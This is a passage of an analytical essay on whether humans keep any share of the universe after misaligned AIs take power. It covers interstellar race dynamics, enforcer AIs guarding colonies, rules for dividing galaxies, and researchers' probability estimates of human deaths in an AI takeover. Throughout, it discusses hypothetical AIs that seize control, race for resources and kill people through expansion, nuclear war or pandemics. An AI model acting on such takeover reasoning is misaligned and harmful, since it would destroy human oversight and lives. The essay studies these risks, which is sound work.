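Being able to delay helps humans get a meaningful share of resources more than it helps them survive, which reverses the usual pattern. An AI can wait a billion years before giving people a galaxy, but it can't wait to give them air, unless it stores scans of their brains and revives them later.

Carlsmith's harder problem is that some agents may have no later use for resources. He imagines "locusts" that just want to grow and consume as fast as possible, and might burn most of a new galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't do this because it wants the matter for paperclips. It might therefore agree to a slower race, but locusts wouldn't because they want to burn resources.

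He lists other ways decent values could be a handicap. An honest AI might lose to one that lies, and an AI that stops to think about its values might lose to one that doesn't. An AI that protects biological humans has a weakness its enemies lack, because humans are fragile and an enemy could threaten them to force concessions.

How much locusts could gain depends on whether there is a practical speed limit that others can also reach. Sandberg calculates that if an expander makes a fraction *f* of its matter into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them, their speed as a fraction of the speed of light is

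v = √(1 − f²)

A civilisation that converts half its matter into energy to launch probes can send them at 87 per cent of the speed of light. Converting 90 per cent of its matter raises the speed to 99.5 per cent, but leaves enough for only a fifth as many probes. Dust and radiation also become more dangerous at higher speeds. At about 99.7 per cent of the speed of light, the thin gas between the stars would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron, although a long, narrow probe could go faster.

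An AI could reach very high speeds without burning whole galaxies. By Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at 96 per cent of the speed of light. He concludes that expanders would use only a very small part of their reachable resources to gain speed. This makes Hanson's wildfire less likely, but even a 1 per cent advantage in speed would get an expander to a galaxy a billion light years away about ten million years earlier. If locusts could keep such an advantage, they would take nearly every distant galaxy.

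### Who reaches a galaxy first, and who keeps it

The race formula estimates the slower AI's share of industry, which may overstate its share of galaxies. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place and can see each other's plans. The richer group can send a probe of the same mass to every target the poorer group chooses, and use its extra energy to get there first. An AI that paused for a month and kept a third of the Solar System's industry might therefore win no distant galaxies.

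The poorer group could respond by secretly concentrating on a few targets and sending faster probes to them. If both groups had reached the speed limit, the poorer one could send more probes and hope that some of its rival's failed on the way. It could also use nearby stars to catch up.

In Sandberg's example, two groups race to a destination 200 light years away. The richer group has 80 per cent of the Solar System's resources and heads straight there at 83 per cent of the speed of light, arriving in 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55 per cent of the speed of light, so the direct trip would take it 361 years. If it first gathers resources from nearby stars and then travels faster, it can arrive in 214 years. But the richer group loses only because it ignored the nearby stars, which a careful superintelligence probably wouldn't do.

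A settled galaxy may be very hard for a rival to take. Wiblin, a presenter at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains why in a discussion of an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. They imagine two civilisations 2.5 million light years apart, each controlling a whole galaxy.

The attacker could combine the light of many stars into a laser of 10³⁵ watts, enough to destroy a planet like Earth in about a thousandth of a second. But it would aim using information 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit stars and planets, whose movements are predictable, but not habitats that changed course at random.

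Fast projectiles could steer towards moving targets. But if they travelled at 90 per cent of the speed of light, the defender could have about a quarter of a million years' warning. The defender would only have to push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them.

Invading ships would have to slow down, and their exhaust would reveal them for thousands of years. According to the passage from Millidge in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), they would also have to carry their own braking fuel. Sandberg calculates that even with a perfect engine, delivering one kilogram at 87 per cent of the speed of light requires launching 3.7 kilograms. He adds that a defender could destroy its own resources before an invader captured them, so an attacker that wanted only resources would have little reason to invade.

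If defence is this strong, whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it. Wiblin expects a settlement period of a few million years to determine who controls most of the universe from then on. Humans who wanted a meaningful share would therefore need AIs to claim galaxies for them during that period.

Nobody has tested any of these weapons, and Carlsmith is wary of people who are confident that space warfare favours the defender. The argument is also much weaker within the Solar System, where an attack could arrive in minutes or hours. Even between galaxies, it applies best to defenders that spread out and keep moving. Biological humans on a planet would be among the easiest targets, so they would need AIs to defend them.

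### Rivals from other civilisations

Aliens could also be competing for the same galaxies. Olson models expanding civilisations as bubbles that grow until they meet, and assumes that none takes territory another has filled. An AI civilisation surrounded by such neighbours would lose more by waiting, because they would settle some of the galaxies it would otherwise have reached.

Suppose the neighbours are at a distance *D* in every direction and everyone expands at nearly the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, they meet halfway. If the AI starts a year late, the meeting point moves half a light year towards it, so it loses about 3 ÷ *D* of its territory, with *D* in light years. If the neighbours are a billion light years away, the AI loses 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its territory by waiting a month, about 17 times as much as it would without aliens. If they are 100 million light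 years away, it loses 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

An AI willing to give up only a billionth for humans would accept a month's delay in the first case but not in the second. Both losses are still tiny compared with what it could lose to an equally strong AI on Earth, which, unlike aliens millions of light years away, could use the Solar System's resources to double its industry.

Aliens would also affect which galaxies are worth aiming for. Sandberg suggests concentrating on galaxies about as far away as the typical distance between civilisations. There are fewer resources nearby, and others have probably already claimed those much further away. If civilisations are rare enough, they will never meet, because the expansion of the universe will separate them first. If they do meet, even a generous promise of 1 per cent of everything would give humans fewer galaxies, because the AIs would have less to divide.

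Who gets a distant galaxy matters only if it changes what is done with it. Wiblin asks whether our descendants would be better than the civilisation that would otherwise settle there. If the aliens are kind and our AIs would make only paperclips, a delay that let the aliens settle more galaxies might be good for the universe as a whole, but humans would benefit only if the aliens shared with them.

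An alien attack on Earth seems unlikely any time soon. Wiblin argues that a hostile civilisation controlling a nearby galaxy could already have destroyed Earth with a laser, but that none has done so in the past billion years. He expects people to be able to place backup settlements on random orbits around the Sun within the next thousand years, though humans confined to Earth by an AI couldn't do this.

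## Making a human share last across interstellar distances

If an AI civilisation granted humans 1 per cent of the cosmic endowment, or about 200 million galaxies, the grant would be worth little unless the AIs still honoured it millions of years later, in places most people would never see. A landowner on Earth can call the police when she finds strangers on her land, but the owner of a galaxy might not hear about them until long after they had built a civilisation there, if at all.

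### How far a message can travel

Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, points out that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. A message travelling at the speed of light would cover a seventeenth of the distance to the nearest star in that time. It would take about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

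The expansion of the universe also limits who can reply. Suppose a probe flies at almost the speed of light to a galaxy *x* billion light years away, measured by today's distances, and then sends a message home. The probe uses up *x* of Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years, and the message needs another *x* to get back, so it arrives only if

x + x < 16.5

Settlers more than 8.25 billion light years away could therefore never report to Earth. A sphere of that radius has an eighth of the volume of the whole reachable region, so settlers could send word back from only about 2.5 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Slower probes would reduce that number further.

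The location of the human share therefore matters as well as its size. The table shows how long messages would take if the human share consisted of the galaxies nearest to Earth, assuming galaxies are evenly spread.

| Human share | Distance from Earth to the edge | Time for a message to go there and back |
|---|---|---|
| A billionth, or 20 galaxies | 16.5 million light years | 33 million years |
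| 0.01 per cent | 770 million light years | 1.6 billion years |
| 1 per cent | 3.6 billion light years | More than 9 billion years |
| 12.5 per cent | 8.25 billion light years | The reply never arrives |

If the AIs instead scattered the human galaxies at random across the reachable universe, people in seven out of eight could never answer a message from Earth. After about 150 billion years, people in even the nearer galaxies could no longer exchange messages unless gravity held their galaxies together, as it does the Milky Way and Andromeda.

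### How humans could lose what they had been given

A galaxy is easiest to steal before its owners reach it. If defence is as strong in space as Wiblin and Millidge think, whoever settles a galaxy first can probably keep it, whether or not they own it. Once settlers had fortified a galaxy reserved for humans, removing them would be as hard as conquering any other galaxy. Forethought doubts that the neighbours would try, since each would rather strengthen its own defences than spend resources on a war over someone else's galaxy.

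Cheating is also hard to detect from far away. In one of Forethought's examples, Earl lives on Earth and Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to run the blissful minds that Andy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. Earl can't tell from Earth what Andy's computers are doing. If he learns after two million years that Andy has cheated, he can stop running the blissful minds, but Andy has already had two million years of them. Humans would have the same problem if they traded a distant galaxy to an AI for services it was supposed to perform there.

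An agreement could fail without anyone cheating if colonies change until they no longer recognise human claims. Suppose each colony has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing on its respect for those claims to the next. After 1,000 generations of colonies, only 37 per cent of the lines would still have it. Probes that fly directly to their targets go through far fewer generations, but the AIs that settle a galaxy may then spend billions of years redesigning themselves. Good error correction can preserve the wording of a rule for that long, but much later AIs may no longer agree on what counts as a human.

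Most of these failures would be partial. If thieves took one human galaxy in a hundred, humans would keep the rest. A few dangers, listed by Jordan Stone and cited by Forethought, could spread much further. The best known is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would destroy all matter inside a bubble growing at the speed of light. It may be physically impossible, but Damon Binder, also cited by Forethought, argues that there is about a 25 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it deliberately.

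If vacuum decay can be triggered, expansion makes it much more dangerous. The reachable universe has at least 10²¹ stars. If a civilisation settled all of them and each settlement had only one chance in 10²¹ of ever triggering vacuum decay, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent. The resulting bubble could kill people on a protected Earth as well as people in distant galaxies, so both minimal provision and a meaningful share could depend on what strangers did very far away.

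### A guard on every probe

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends what governments should do rather than predicting what will happen. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and use the time to align it. The AIs then help humans settle the stars. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team worried that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington, so it moved this material from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance.

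One suggestion in the supplement is that every probe sent to colonise another star system could carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligence that stops the colony from sending out probes to seize other people's resources. Forethought developed the idea into a fuller proposal in August 2026. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose nightwatchman state only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

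Forethought proposes prevention instead of punishment. People would agree on a short universal code before the first dangerous probe leaves. The code would protect property and forbid anyone to destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. Each probe would carry an AI, here called an enforcer, to apply the code wherever the probe lands. Very slow probes and probes that can't copy themselves could go without an enforcer, because they couldn't win a race for territory.

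The enforcer would have to become and remain the most powerful agent in the new colony. It would watch industrial growth and make sure that any new superintelligence either shared its aims or was too weak to interfere with it. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the enforcer and obeyed any rules against wasteful racing. It could also inspect computers for forbidden activities. If Earl and Andy wanted a binding contract, the enforcer in Andromeda could check Andy's computers on the spot, so Earl wouldn't have to wait two million years to find out whether Andy had cheated.

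Forethought treats some other functions as optional. The enforcers might collect taxes to fund scientific research or defence against aliens, and could receive radio updates if someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe.

Under this scheme, settlers couldn't steal an empty human galaxy because their local enforcer would stop the ship from leaving. But every colony would need an enforcer, since a single unguarded one could send thieves to every reserved galaxy in its neighbourhood. An enforcer sent out later might not catch up in time. Suppose a rogue probe leaves at 99 per cent of the speed of light, and an enforcer follows 1,000 years later at 99.5 per cent. The chase would take nearly 200,000 years, about twice as long as light takes to cross the Milky Way. By then the probe might already have settled many stars.

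Enforcers would make an existing grant much safer, but they wouldn't give misaligned AIs a reason to make one. The enforcers would serve whoever wrote the code, and misaligned AIs might well want a code that protects them from one another but leaves humans out.

### Lock-in, shared flaws and surveillance

Forethought regards its proposal as a lock-in event, meaning it would fix part of the future more or less permanently. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could preserve its writers' moral mistakes, but rogue colonies would find ways around or rewrite one that was too narrow or too easy to change.

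Avi Parrack long opposed strong space governance because he feared tyranny, but he came to favour a softer kind of lock-in, in which enforcers would prevent catastrophe and tyranny but later generations could amend the definitions of both. The appeal of this depends on who could amend them. Forethought suggests that a universal vote might add a new prohibition. If digital minds vastly outnumbered biological humans, they could use the same procedure to remove protections for human property from the code. Humans would be safer if no vote could cancel their share, but permanent rules like that are what worry people about lock-in.

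A hidden flaw in the enforcers could also affect every colony, because each enforcer would be too strong for the local inhabitants to overrule. Forethought considers building enforcers to several different designs. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, using only one gives a 99 per cent chance that every colony is safe and a 1 per cent chance that none is. With 100 independent designs, each guarding a hundredth of the territory, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is flawed.

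If the flaw only allowed local theft, the 100 designs would protect humans better, since humans would almost certainly keep most of their galaxies. If it allowed vacuum decay, one reliable design would be much better, because a single failure could destroy everything within the bubble's reach. A system that guards against both has to compromise. Forethought's standard for reliability is an expected number of failures well below one, across all colonies and all of time.

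The third drawback is surveillance. An enforcer might have to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system, and enough of the system's computing to detect mass suffering. Forethought wants the enforcer to ignore everything else, and thinks future AI systems could be provably unable to exceed their instructions. If such guarantees turned out to be impossible, Forethought would probably oppose the scheme. Biological humans face a trade-off, because an enforcer strong enough to keep AIs out of human territory could also control the people living there.

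To limit the loss of freedom, the enforcers could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Forethought suggests that the great majority of lives might be lived after that point. A cluster of galaxies owned entirely by humans would then be safe from outsiders, but a human planet in a galaxy full of AIs would lose its protection while its neighbours could still attack it. Humans would therefore be better off with whole clusters than with the same number of stars scattered among AI colonies.

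Some people would introduce an enforcer before anyone leaves the Solar System. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes one as the central part of a treaty between the United States and China to avert an all-out race to superintelligence. Like Plan A, its main scenario assumes that people have largely solved alignment. Humans would then still have a say in the first version of the code, and could include their own share before later colonies inherited it.

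### Ways of dividing space

An enforcer that protects property needs to know who owns what. Some schemes for dividing resources give everyone the same amount, some let people buy and sell, and others leave most of the decision to later generations.

| Scheme | How it works | Main risk for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Equal grants | Each person receives the same amount of territory | A growing population divides it into smaller parts |
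| Tradable titles | People may sell what they receive | Rich people or AIs buy most of it |
| Inalienable titles | Nobody may sell, lease or pledge their territory | Owners can't exchange it for something they need more |
| Auction | Territory goes to the highest bidder | Wealth at the time of the sale decides who owns space |
| Reserved region | Humans collectively own everything within a boundary | They can't grow beyond it |
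| Deferred division | Later generations allocate most of the territory | Someone seizes it first |

Humans keep control in Plan A, so it can consider dividing the whole endowment among people. With 20 billion galaxies and eight billion people, an equal division would give each person two and a half galaxies. If humans held only 1 per cent of the endowment, 40 people would share each galaxy, and each person would still own more than a billion stars.

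An auction would produce very different holdings. World wealth averages roughly $60,000 a person, or $480 trillion in total. If all the galaxies together sold for that amount, each would cost $24,000. Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would buy seven million of them, while someone with $100 could afford a small part of one, containing at least 200 million stars. If the galaxies together sold for less than 1 per cent of world wealth, or under $240 each, a later government might well cancel the sale as unfair. Giving everyone an equal budget for the auction would remove the advantage of existing wealth while still letting people choose which galaxies they wanted.

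The epilogue to Plan A combines equal grants with trade. A commenter on *AI 2040* calculates that each person's grant would be worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of all reachable resources. He doubts that most people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the grants. He also worries that some owners might want to be worshipped in their territory, and that others might found societies based on a religious or political doctrine.

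Plan A answers part of this worry with rules against slavery and torture. According to the supplement, even an advanced superintelligence might have to think hard about what those words cover. Brainwashing is even harder to define. One commenter imagined a settler telling an obedient AI to keep him faithful to his beliefs forever, and others copying him to prove their own loyalty. Another replied that few dogmas last unchanged for even a few hundred years, and that agreements to tolerate one another have worked better than religious wars. That is a reasonable reading of history, but earlier believers had no machine that could keep their beliefs from changing.

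Dividing space in stages would leave room to correct mistakes. One possibility raised in the supplement is to distribute 10 per cent of resources now, another 10 per cent in a century and another 10 per cent in a millennium. An alternative is to allocate everything within 1,000 light years first, then each further shell of 1,000 light years through a later contest or civic process. The first shell holds only around ten million stars, less than one part in ten trillion of the endowment, so early mistakes would affect very little. But people might copy themselves or have many children to gain influence over the later rounds. Counting all copies of one person as a single claimant would reduce that incentive, though it wouldn't stop someone from raising millions of loyal children.

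Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* similarly recommends delaying decisions about space and making any new global arrangements explicitly temporary. But 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* points out that private companies want to profit from space and governments fear that rivals will dominate it, so a long delay might require more international agreement than anyone could obtain. It therefore recommends settling some questions early, including how to resolve property disputes or allocate property in advance.

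### The dispute over tradable galaxies

In July 2026, the epilogue set off an argument about whether tradable galaxies would make today's inequality permanent. In it, some people buy up others' galaxies, so wealth from before superintelligence turns into lasting control of space. The poorest people are still rich by 2026 standards, and the epilogue presents the inequality as a tolerable drawback of an otherwise wonderful future.

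One critic thought the tradeoff wasn't worth it, because cosmic wealth buys longer lives as well as luxuries like mansions, which soon become big enough. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long. People with less would die much sooner because of how wealth happened to be distributed in one decade. The critic added that people in today's rich countries still die because they can't afford medicine or housing, even though these countries are far wealthier than any country was 500 years ago.

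The point about lifespans applies mainly to digital minds. A biological human who needs 22,500 watts for food and other energy could, in principle, live for more than 10³² years on the light the Sun will emit in its lifetime, if someone could store it. One star therefore provides practically unlimited energy for a person with one body and no descendants. If people want children, copies of themselves or faster minds, that energy becomes limiting, and the difference between one galaxy and a thousand matters a great deal.

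The critic proposed banning sales altogether. Many countries already ban the sale of organs, and American law prevents people from signing away their Social Security benefits. By contrast, after the fall of the Soviet Union, Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies and many sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a small group had gained control. The supplement considers a waiting period before people could sell their galaxies, which would help anyone who didn't yet understand what they owned, but calls even this somewhat paternalistic.

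Both sides recognise that the rules could affect behaviour long before interstellar travel. If people expect superintelligence to freeze everyone's wealth, they have reason to grab as much as possible first and to resist safety measures that might slow them down. The supplement warns about this kind of jockeying. The epilogue sets aside 10 per cent of resources for people who behaved altruistically, but the critic expected people to find ways to qualify without doing much good. The critic still placed Plan A among the best 5 per cent of futures that seem likely, and would be grateful to get it.

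Another commenter thought even the epilogue's stable inequality was optimistic, since rich owners could use their wealth to change the law and take more. Enforcers might prevent outright theft between colonies but wouldn't prevent a legal purchase or an unfair tax.

The dispute is about inequality between people, but letting people sell their shares also affects whether humans as a group keep theirs. Sales between humans leave the total unchanged, but every sale to an AI reduces it, and AIs that manage most of the economy would be the richest buyers. A rule that let people sell only to other humans would prevent this. It would also have to cover long leases and loans, or an AI could gain control of a galaxy while a human kept the title.

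### What the Outer Space Treaty covers

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans "national appropriation" of outer space and celestial bodies by claims of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. It was not written with ownership of galaxies in mind, but it has no distance limit, so in theory it covers Andromeda as well as the Moon.

Lawyers disagree about whom the ban applies to. Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, an essay defending space as a commons, argues that until recently the usual interpretation ruled out private as well as national ownership, because a private title needs a state to guarantee it. Others think companies may own materials once they have extracted them. The treaty also leaves every state free to explore and use space, so some people treat space as open to anyone who gets there, while others treat it as the collective property of humanity.

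Governments have begun to disagree about who may own space resources. A Guardian editorial (2025) noted that the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have systems for licensing the use of these resources, while Russia and China defend space as common property. No company yet has a viable way to mine space resources and sell them on Earth, but the disagreement will matter much more if AIs make space industry profitable. If a company may own whatever it extracts, it could dismantle Mercury and own the whole resulting Dyson swarm without claiming the planet.

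Plan A's galaxy tickets would probably need a new treaty, since a government can't easily guarantee titles to territory it isn't allowed to claim. The treaty could have an international authority license space mining, as one does for the deep seabed, or it could give states transferable rights, like those some lawyers propose by analogy with satellite orbits. The Guardian mentions an arrangement like Antarctica's that would allow only uses needed for survival, such as extracting water. Any of these could help people on or near Earth, where governments can inspect and punish companies.

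The treaty would not bind an AI civilisation that had taken power. It binds states, not AIs, and makes them responsible for their companies, and a state can withdraw with a year's notice. It could affect distant galaxies only indirectly, through the rules that humans established while governments could still enforce them. The most urgent of these rules concern the Solar System. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by taking unclaimed resources there, perhaps gaining a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. It could then outgrow everyone else without using force, and any plan for dividing the galaxies would depend on its consent.

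### How the rules would change the expansion

The choice of ownership rules also affects when probes leave, how fast they fly and who sends them.

| Rule | Launch date | Probe speed | Who settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever arrives first becomes the owner | As early as possible | As high as possible | AIs with the most industry |
| Titles settled before launch | After an agreement | High enough to balance distance against fuel | Owners, or carriers they hire |
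| A human region around Earth | At once for AIs, later for humans | High for AIs, flexible for humans | Humans nearby and AIs beyond |
| Launch first and allocate later | At once | Lower speeds leave more time to decide | Enforcers, until owners take over |

If ownership goes to whoever arrives first, humans can expect almost nothing, since AIs will build the probes and can send them first. Settling titles in advance removes this reason to race, provided that enforcers protect them. But owners would still need a way to reach their galaxies. In Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch, sending two probes to a single galaxy takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in 17 years. An AI with a Dyson swarm could easily supply that much, but an ordinary owner couldn't, so a useful grant would have to include a right to energy for a launch or to a place on somebody else's probe.

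Rules against racing could be very wasteful if they simply imposed a low speed limit. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, cutting the speed of probes from 99 to 80 per cent of the speed of light would put about four-fifths of the galaxies out of reach. Delaying every launch by 1,000 years to design the enforcers and agree on a code would waste far less, about one part in 5.5 million of the endowment. Humans with a 1 per cent share would lose about 36 galaxies out of their 200 million. It would be better for the rules to limit how much matter colonies burn for small gains in speed, and to let fast probes leave late.

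Giving humans a region around Earth would remove most of the pressure to expand quickly. If they owned the nearest 1 per cent of galaxies and enforcers kept everyone else out, they would have more than 20 billion years before the furthest of those galaxies became unreachable, even for a ship travelling at nearly the speed of light. Many of the brighter stars would have burned out by then, but biological humans could settle the region at their own pace. Nearby galaxies would also be more useful to owners who stayed on Earth. They could, in principle, mine one and have some of its output sent home, whereas nothing could ever return from seven-eighths of the galaxies within reach.

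People could also take time to reflect without delaying the launch. A probe travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light would take 1.25 billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away, while a radio message would take one billion, ignoring the expansion of the universe. People at home could debate who should own that galaxy for nearly 250 million years after the launch, and their decision would still arrive before the probe. If the probe travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light, they would have about ten million years. The enforcer on board would hold the galaxy in trust until the owners took over. It would need a reliable way to recognise a genuine message, because anyone who could forge one could claim the galaxy.

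## Combining the estimates into a probability

Whether humans survive a takeover depends on what the AI wants, how much it gives up by sparing people, and how violently it takes power. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt combines guesses about all three into one estimate. His figures assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over, so they don't depend on how likely a takeover is.

### From small motivations to extinction

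Greenblatt begins with the danger that industrial expansion kills people, for example by boiling the oceans. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because it cares slightly or because someone else would pay it. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that the motivation isn't enough. The AI might be impatient or racing a rival, or it might never get round to acting on such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations. The chance that a small motivation exists and is enough is therefore

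0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

which he rounds to 70 per cent.

A stronger motivation could overcome most of these obstacles. Greenblatt gives a 30 per cent chance that the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping humans alive, so he cuts the 20 per cent to 15. The chance of success rises to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72 per cent, and the chance of failure falls to 28 per cent. Because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, he settles on a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

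He doesn't explain the 15 per cent, but it equals the chance that the AI has no motivation to spare anyone, and he expects such an AI to kill everybody. The remaining 10 per cent would then cover AIs that want people alive but save only some of them.

Two other dangers could also cause extinction. Greenblatt gives a 4 per cent chance that an AI wipes out humanity because it wants people dead, or wants to alter them so drastically that he counts it as death. If expansion doesn't kill everyone, he gives a 5 per cent chance that the takeover itself does. Treating the three dangers as independent, the chance that at least one of them causes extinction is

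1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) = 0.225

or 22.5 per cent. Adding the three figures gives 24 per cent, which would be correct if only one of the dangers could ever occur. Greenblatt rounds the total to 25 per cent, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in his guesses.

### Why expected deaths are higher

Billions of people could die even if the species survived. Greenblatt estimates that about 35 per cent of people would die, on average, in futures without extinction. The expected share of humanity that dies is then

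0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

or roughly half. A person alive at the takeover would therefore be about twice as likely to die as the species would be to go extinct.

His other figures almost reproduce the 35 per cent. In futures where the species survives, they imply that expansion kills about 16 per cent of people on average and the takeover about 21 per cent. Hostile AIs kill about 3 per cent, assuming they kill 70 per cent of people whenever they kill many but not all. The chance of surviving all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64 per cent, so 36 per cent of people would die.

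The figure for the takeover is the largest of the three and very hard to estimate. In the comments on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt says he was moderately persuaded by an argument that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Others reply that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI might not. One commenter worries that a rogue AI could start a nuclear war to help it take power. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. He also thinks mass deaths are more likely if there are many rogue AIs, since only one of them would need to benefit from a pandemic to start one.

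### Comparing the published forecasts

Other forecasters reach very different numbers, partly because they forecast different events. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano gives about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover causes billions of deaths. He has separately put the chance of a takeover at 22 per cent and the chance of a takeover that kills most humans at 11 per cent, which also implies that half of takeovers would be that deadly.

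Under the same post, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that more than 99 per cent of people die, and a two-thirds chance of complete extinction if that happened. He later lowered the first estimate to 20 per cent.

MacAskill is more hopeful, and thinks it more likely than not, perhaps at least 80 per cent likely, that the human species would survive past 2100 after losing power to AIs. John Clark Levin, who disagrees with Greenblatt's estimate, expects about 89 per cent of people to die in a takeover. The table's figure of 78 per cent for extinction or near-extinction is calculated from Levin's other numbers.

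| Forecaster | Event, assuming AIs take power | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, in his 2025 notes | Every human dies within 300 years because of the takeover | 25% |
| Greenblatt, in a later comment | Expansion kills over half of humanity, or does something as bad to them | 35% |
| Christiano | Billions of people die | 50% |
| Levin | Humanity dies out, or only a tiny remnant lives on in a kind of zoo | 78% |
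| MacAskill | The human species survives past 2100 | Over 50%, perhaps 80% or more |

Christiano's 50 per cent is the chance that billions of people die, whereas Greenblatt's similar figure is the expected share of people killed. If "billions" means at least two billion out of eight, Christiano's figure is compatible with expected deaths of about 13 to 62 per cent of the population. Christiano is most concerned about conflict between AIs, while much of Greenblatt's estimate comes from AIs with no reason to spare anyone.

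MacAskill's figure covers a wider range of scenarios than Greenblatt's, which covers only takeovers by misaligned AIs. MacAskill expects that in most cases where humans lose power, they will feel fairly comfortable about it.

Soares is much more confident that humans would die, though he gives no percentage in that exchange. He disagrees mainly with Greenblatt's 85 per cent, because he thinks making an AI care even a tiny amount is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also uses a broader definition of death. If an AI destroyed everyone's bodies and aliens later restored their minds, he would still say the AI had killed them.

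A commenter on the Redwood Research notes accepts Greenblatt's reasoning but puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The commenter gives 1 per cent to preferences learned in training, 1 per cent to trade with human survivors in other branches of history, and 5 to 10 per cent to dealings with aliens. "Caring" in this estimate therefore includes trade with others, so the estimate is directly comparable with the 85 per cent.

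### Few deaths or almost everyone

Levin argues that advanced AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, so they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Societies also tend to withstand damage until their defences fail, and then collapse quickly. In a pandemic, for example, hospitals keep deaths down until they have too many patients. Levin compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

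Greenblatt's figure of 50 per cent expected deaths is an average across possible takeovers, not a forecast that half of humanity will die. If every takeover killed either everyone or no one, the same average would mean a 50 per cent chance of extinction, twice Greenblatt's figure.

The comparison with airliners is weaker for an AI that can choose whom to kill, because it might kill the people who could stop it and then shelter the rest. Levin's point about resistance also assumes people can still fight when the planet begins to heat up, whereas Greenblatt assumes the AI already has effectively all power by then. Levin's argument therefore applies more strongly to deaths during the takeover than from the expansion that follows.

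Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate its losses carefully. He imagines a physics experiment that upsets the AI's understanding of the world so badly that it decides to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. This would raise Greenblatt's 4 per cent estimate for AIs that want people dead.

Levin's own numbers raise another question. He gives a 29 per cent chance of extinction or a tiny remnant, an 8 per cent chance of deaths between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 63 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent of people die. These figures cover all futures, not just takeovers. His 89 per cent follows if takeovers occur only in the first two groups and half of humanity dies, on average, in the second:

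(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) = 0.89

This excludes a nearly bloodless takeover. If such takeovers accounted for 10 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths after a takeover would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or 70 per cent. His disagreement with Greenblatt is therefore partly about whether an AI could take power without killing many people.

### Changing one guess at a time

Let *m* be the chance that the AI has some motivation to spare humans, *a* the chance that an AI hostile to humans causes extinction, and *t* the chance that the takeover does. If only an AI with no motivation kills everyone through expansion, the chance of extinction is

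1 − m × (1 − a) × (1 − t)

The table changes one of Greenblatt's guesses at a time and keeps the others fixed. The last column also counts deaths in futures where the species survives.

| Change | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| The AI certainly has some motivation | 9% | 42% |
| The chance of a motivation is 50% | 54% | 71% |
| The chance of a motivation is 12.5% | 89% | 93% |
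| Motivation fails half the time, but some people survive | 22% | 64% |
| Motivation fails half the time, and then nobody survives | 61% | 73% |
| Hostile AIs have a 20% chance of causing extinction | 35% | 59% |
| The takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction | 39% | 61% |
| The takeover kills nobody | 18% | 34% |

The probability that the AI has some motivation to spare humans affects the risk of extinction far more than any other estimate. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 per cent with 12.5 per cent, the middle of the commenter's range, brings his fairly optimistic forecast close to Soares's view. But a bloodless takeover would reduce expected deaths more than certainty that the AI had such a motivation, because an AI that wants humans to survive might still kill billions of them while seizing power.

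In two of the rows, motivation fails half the time, as it could in a close race between AIs. The chance of extinction would then be 22 per cent if each AI still sheltered a few people, and 61 per cent if none did.

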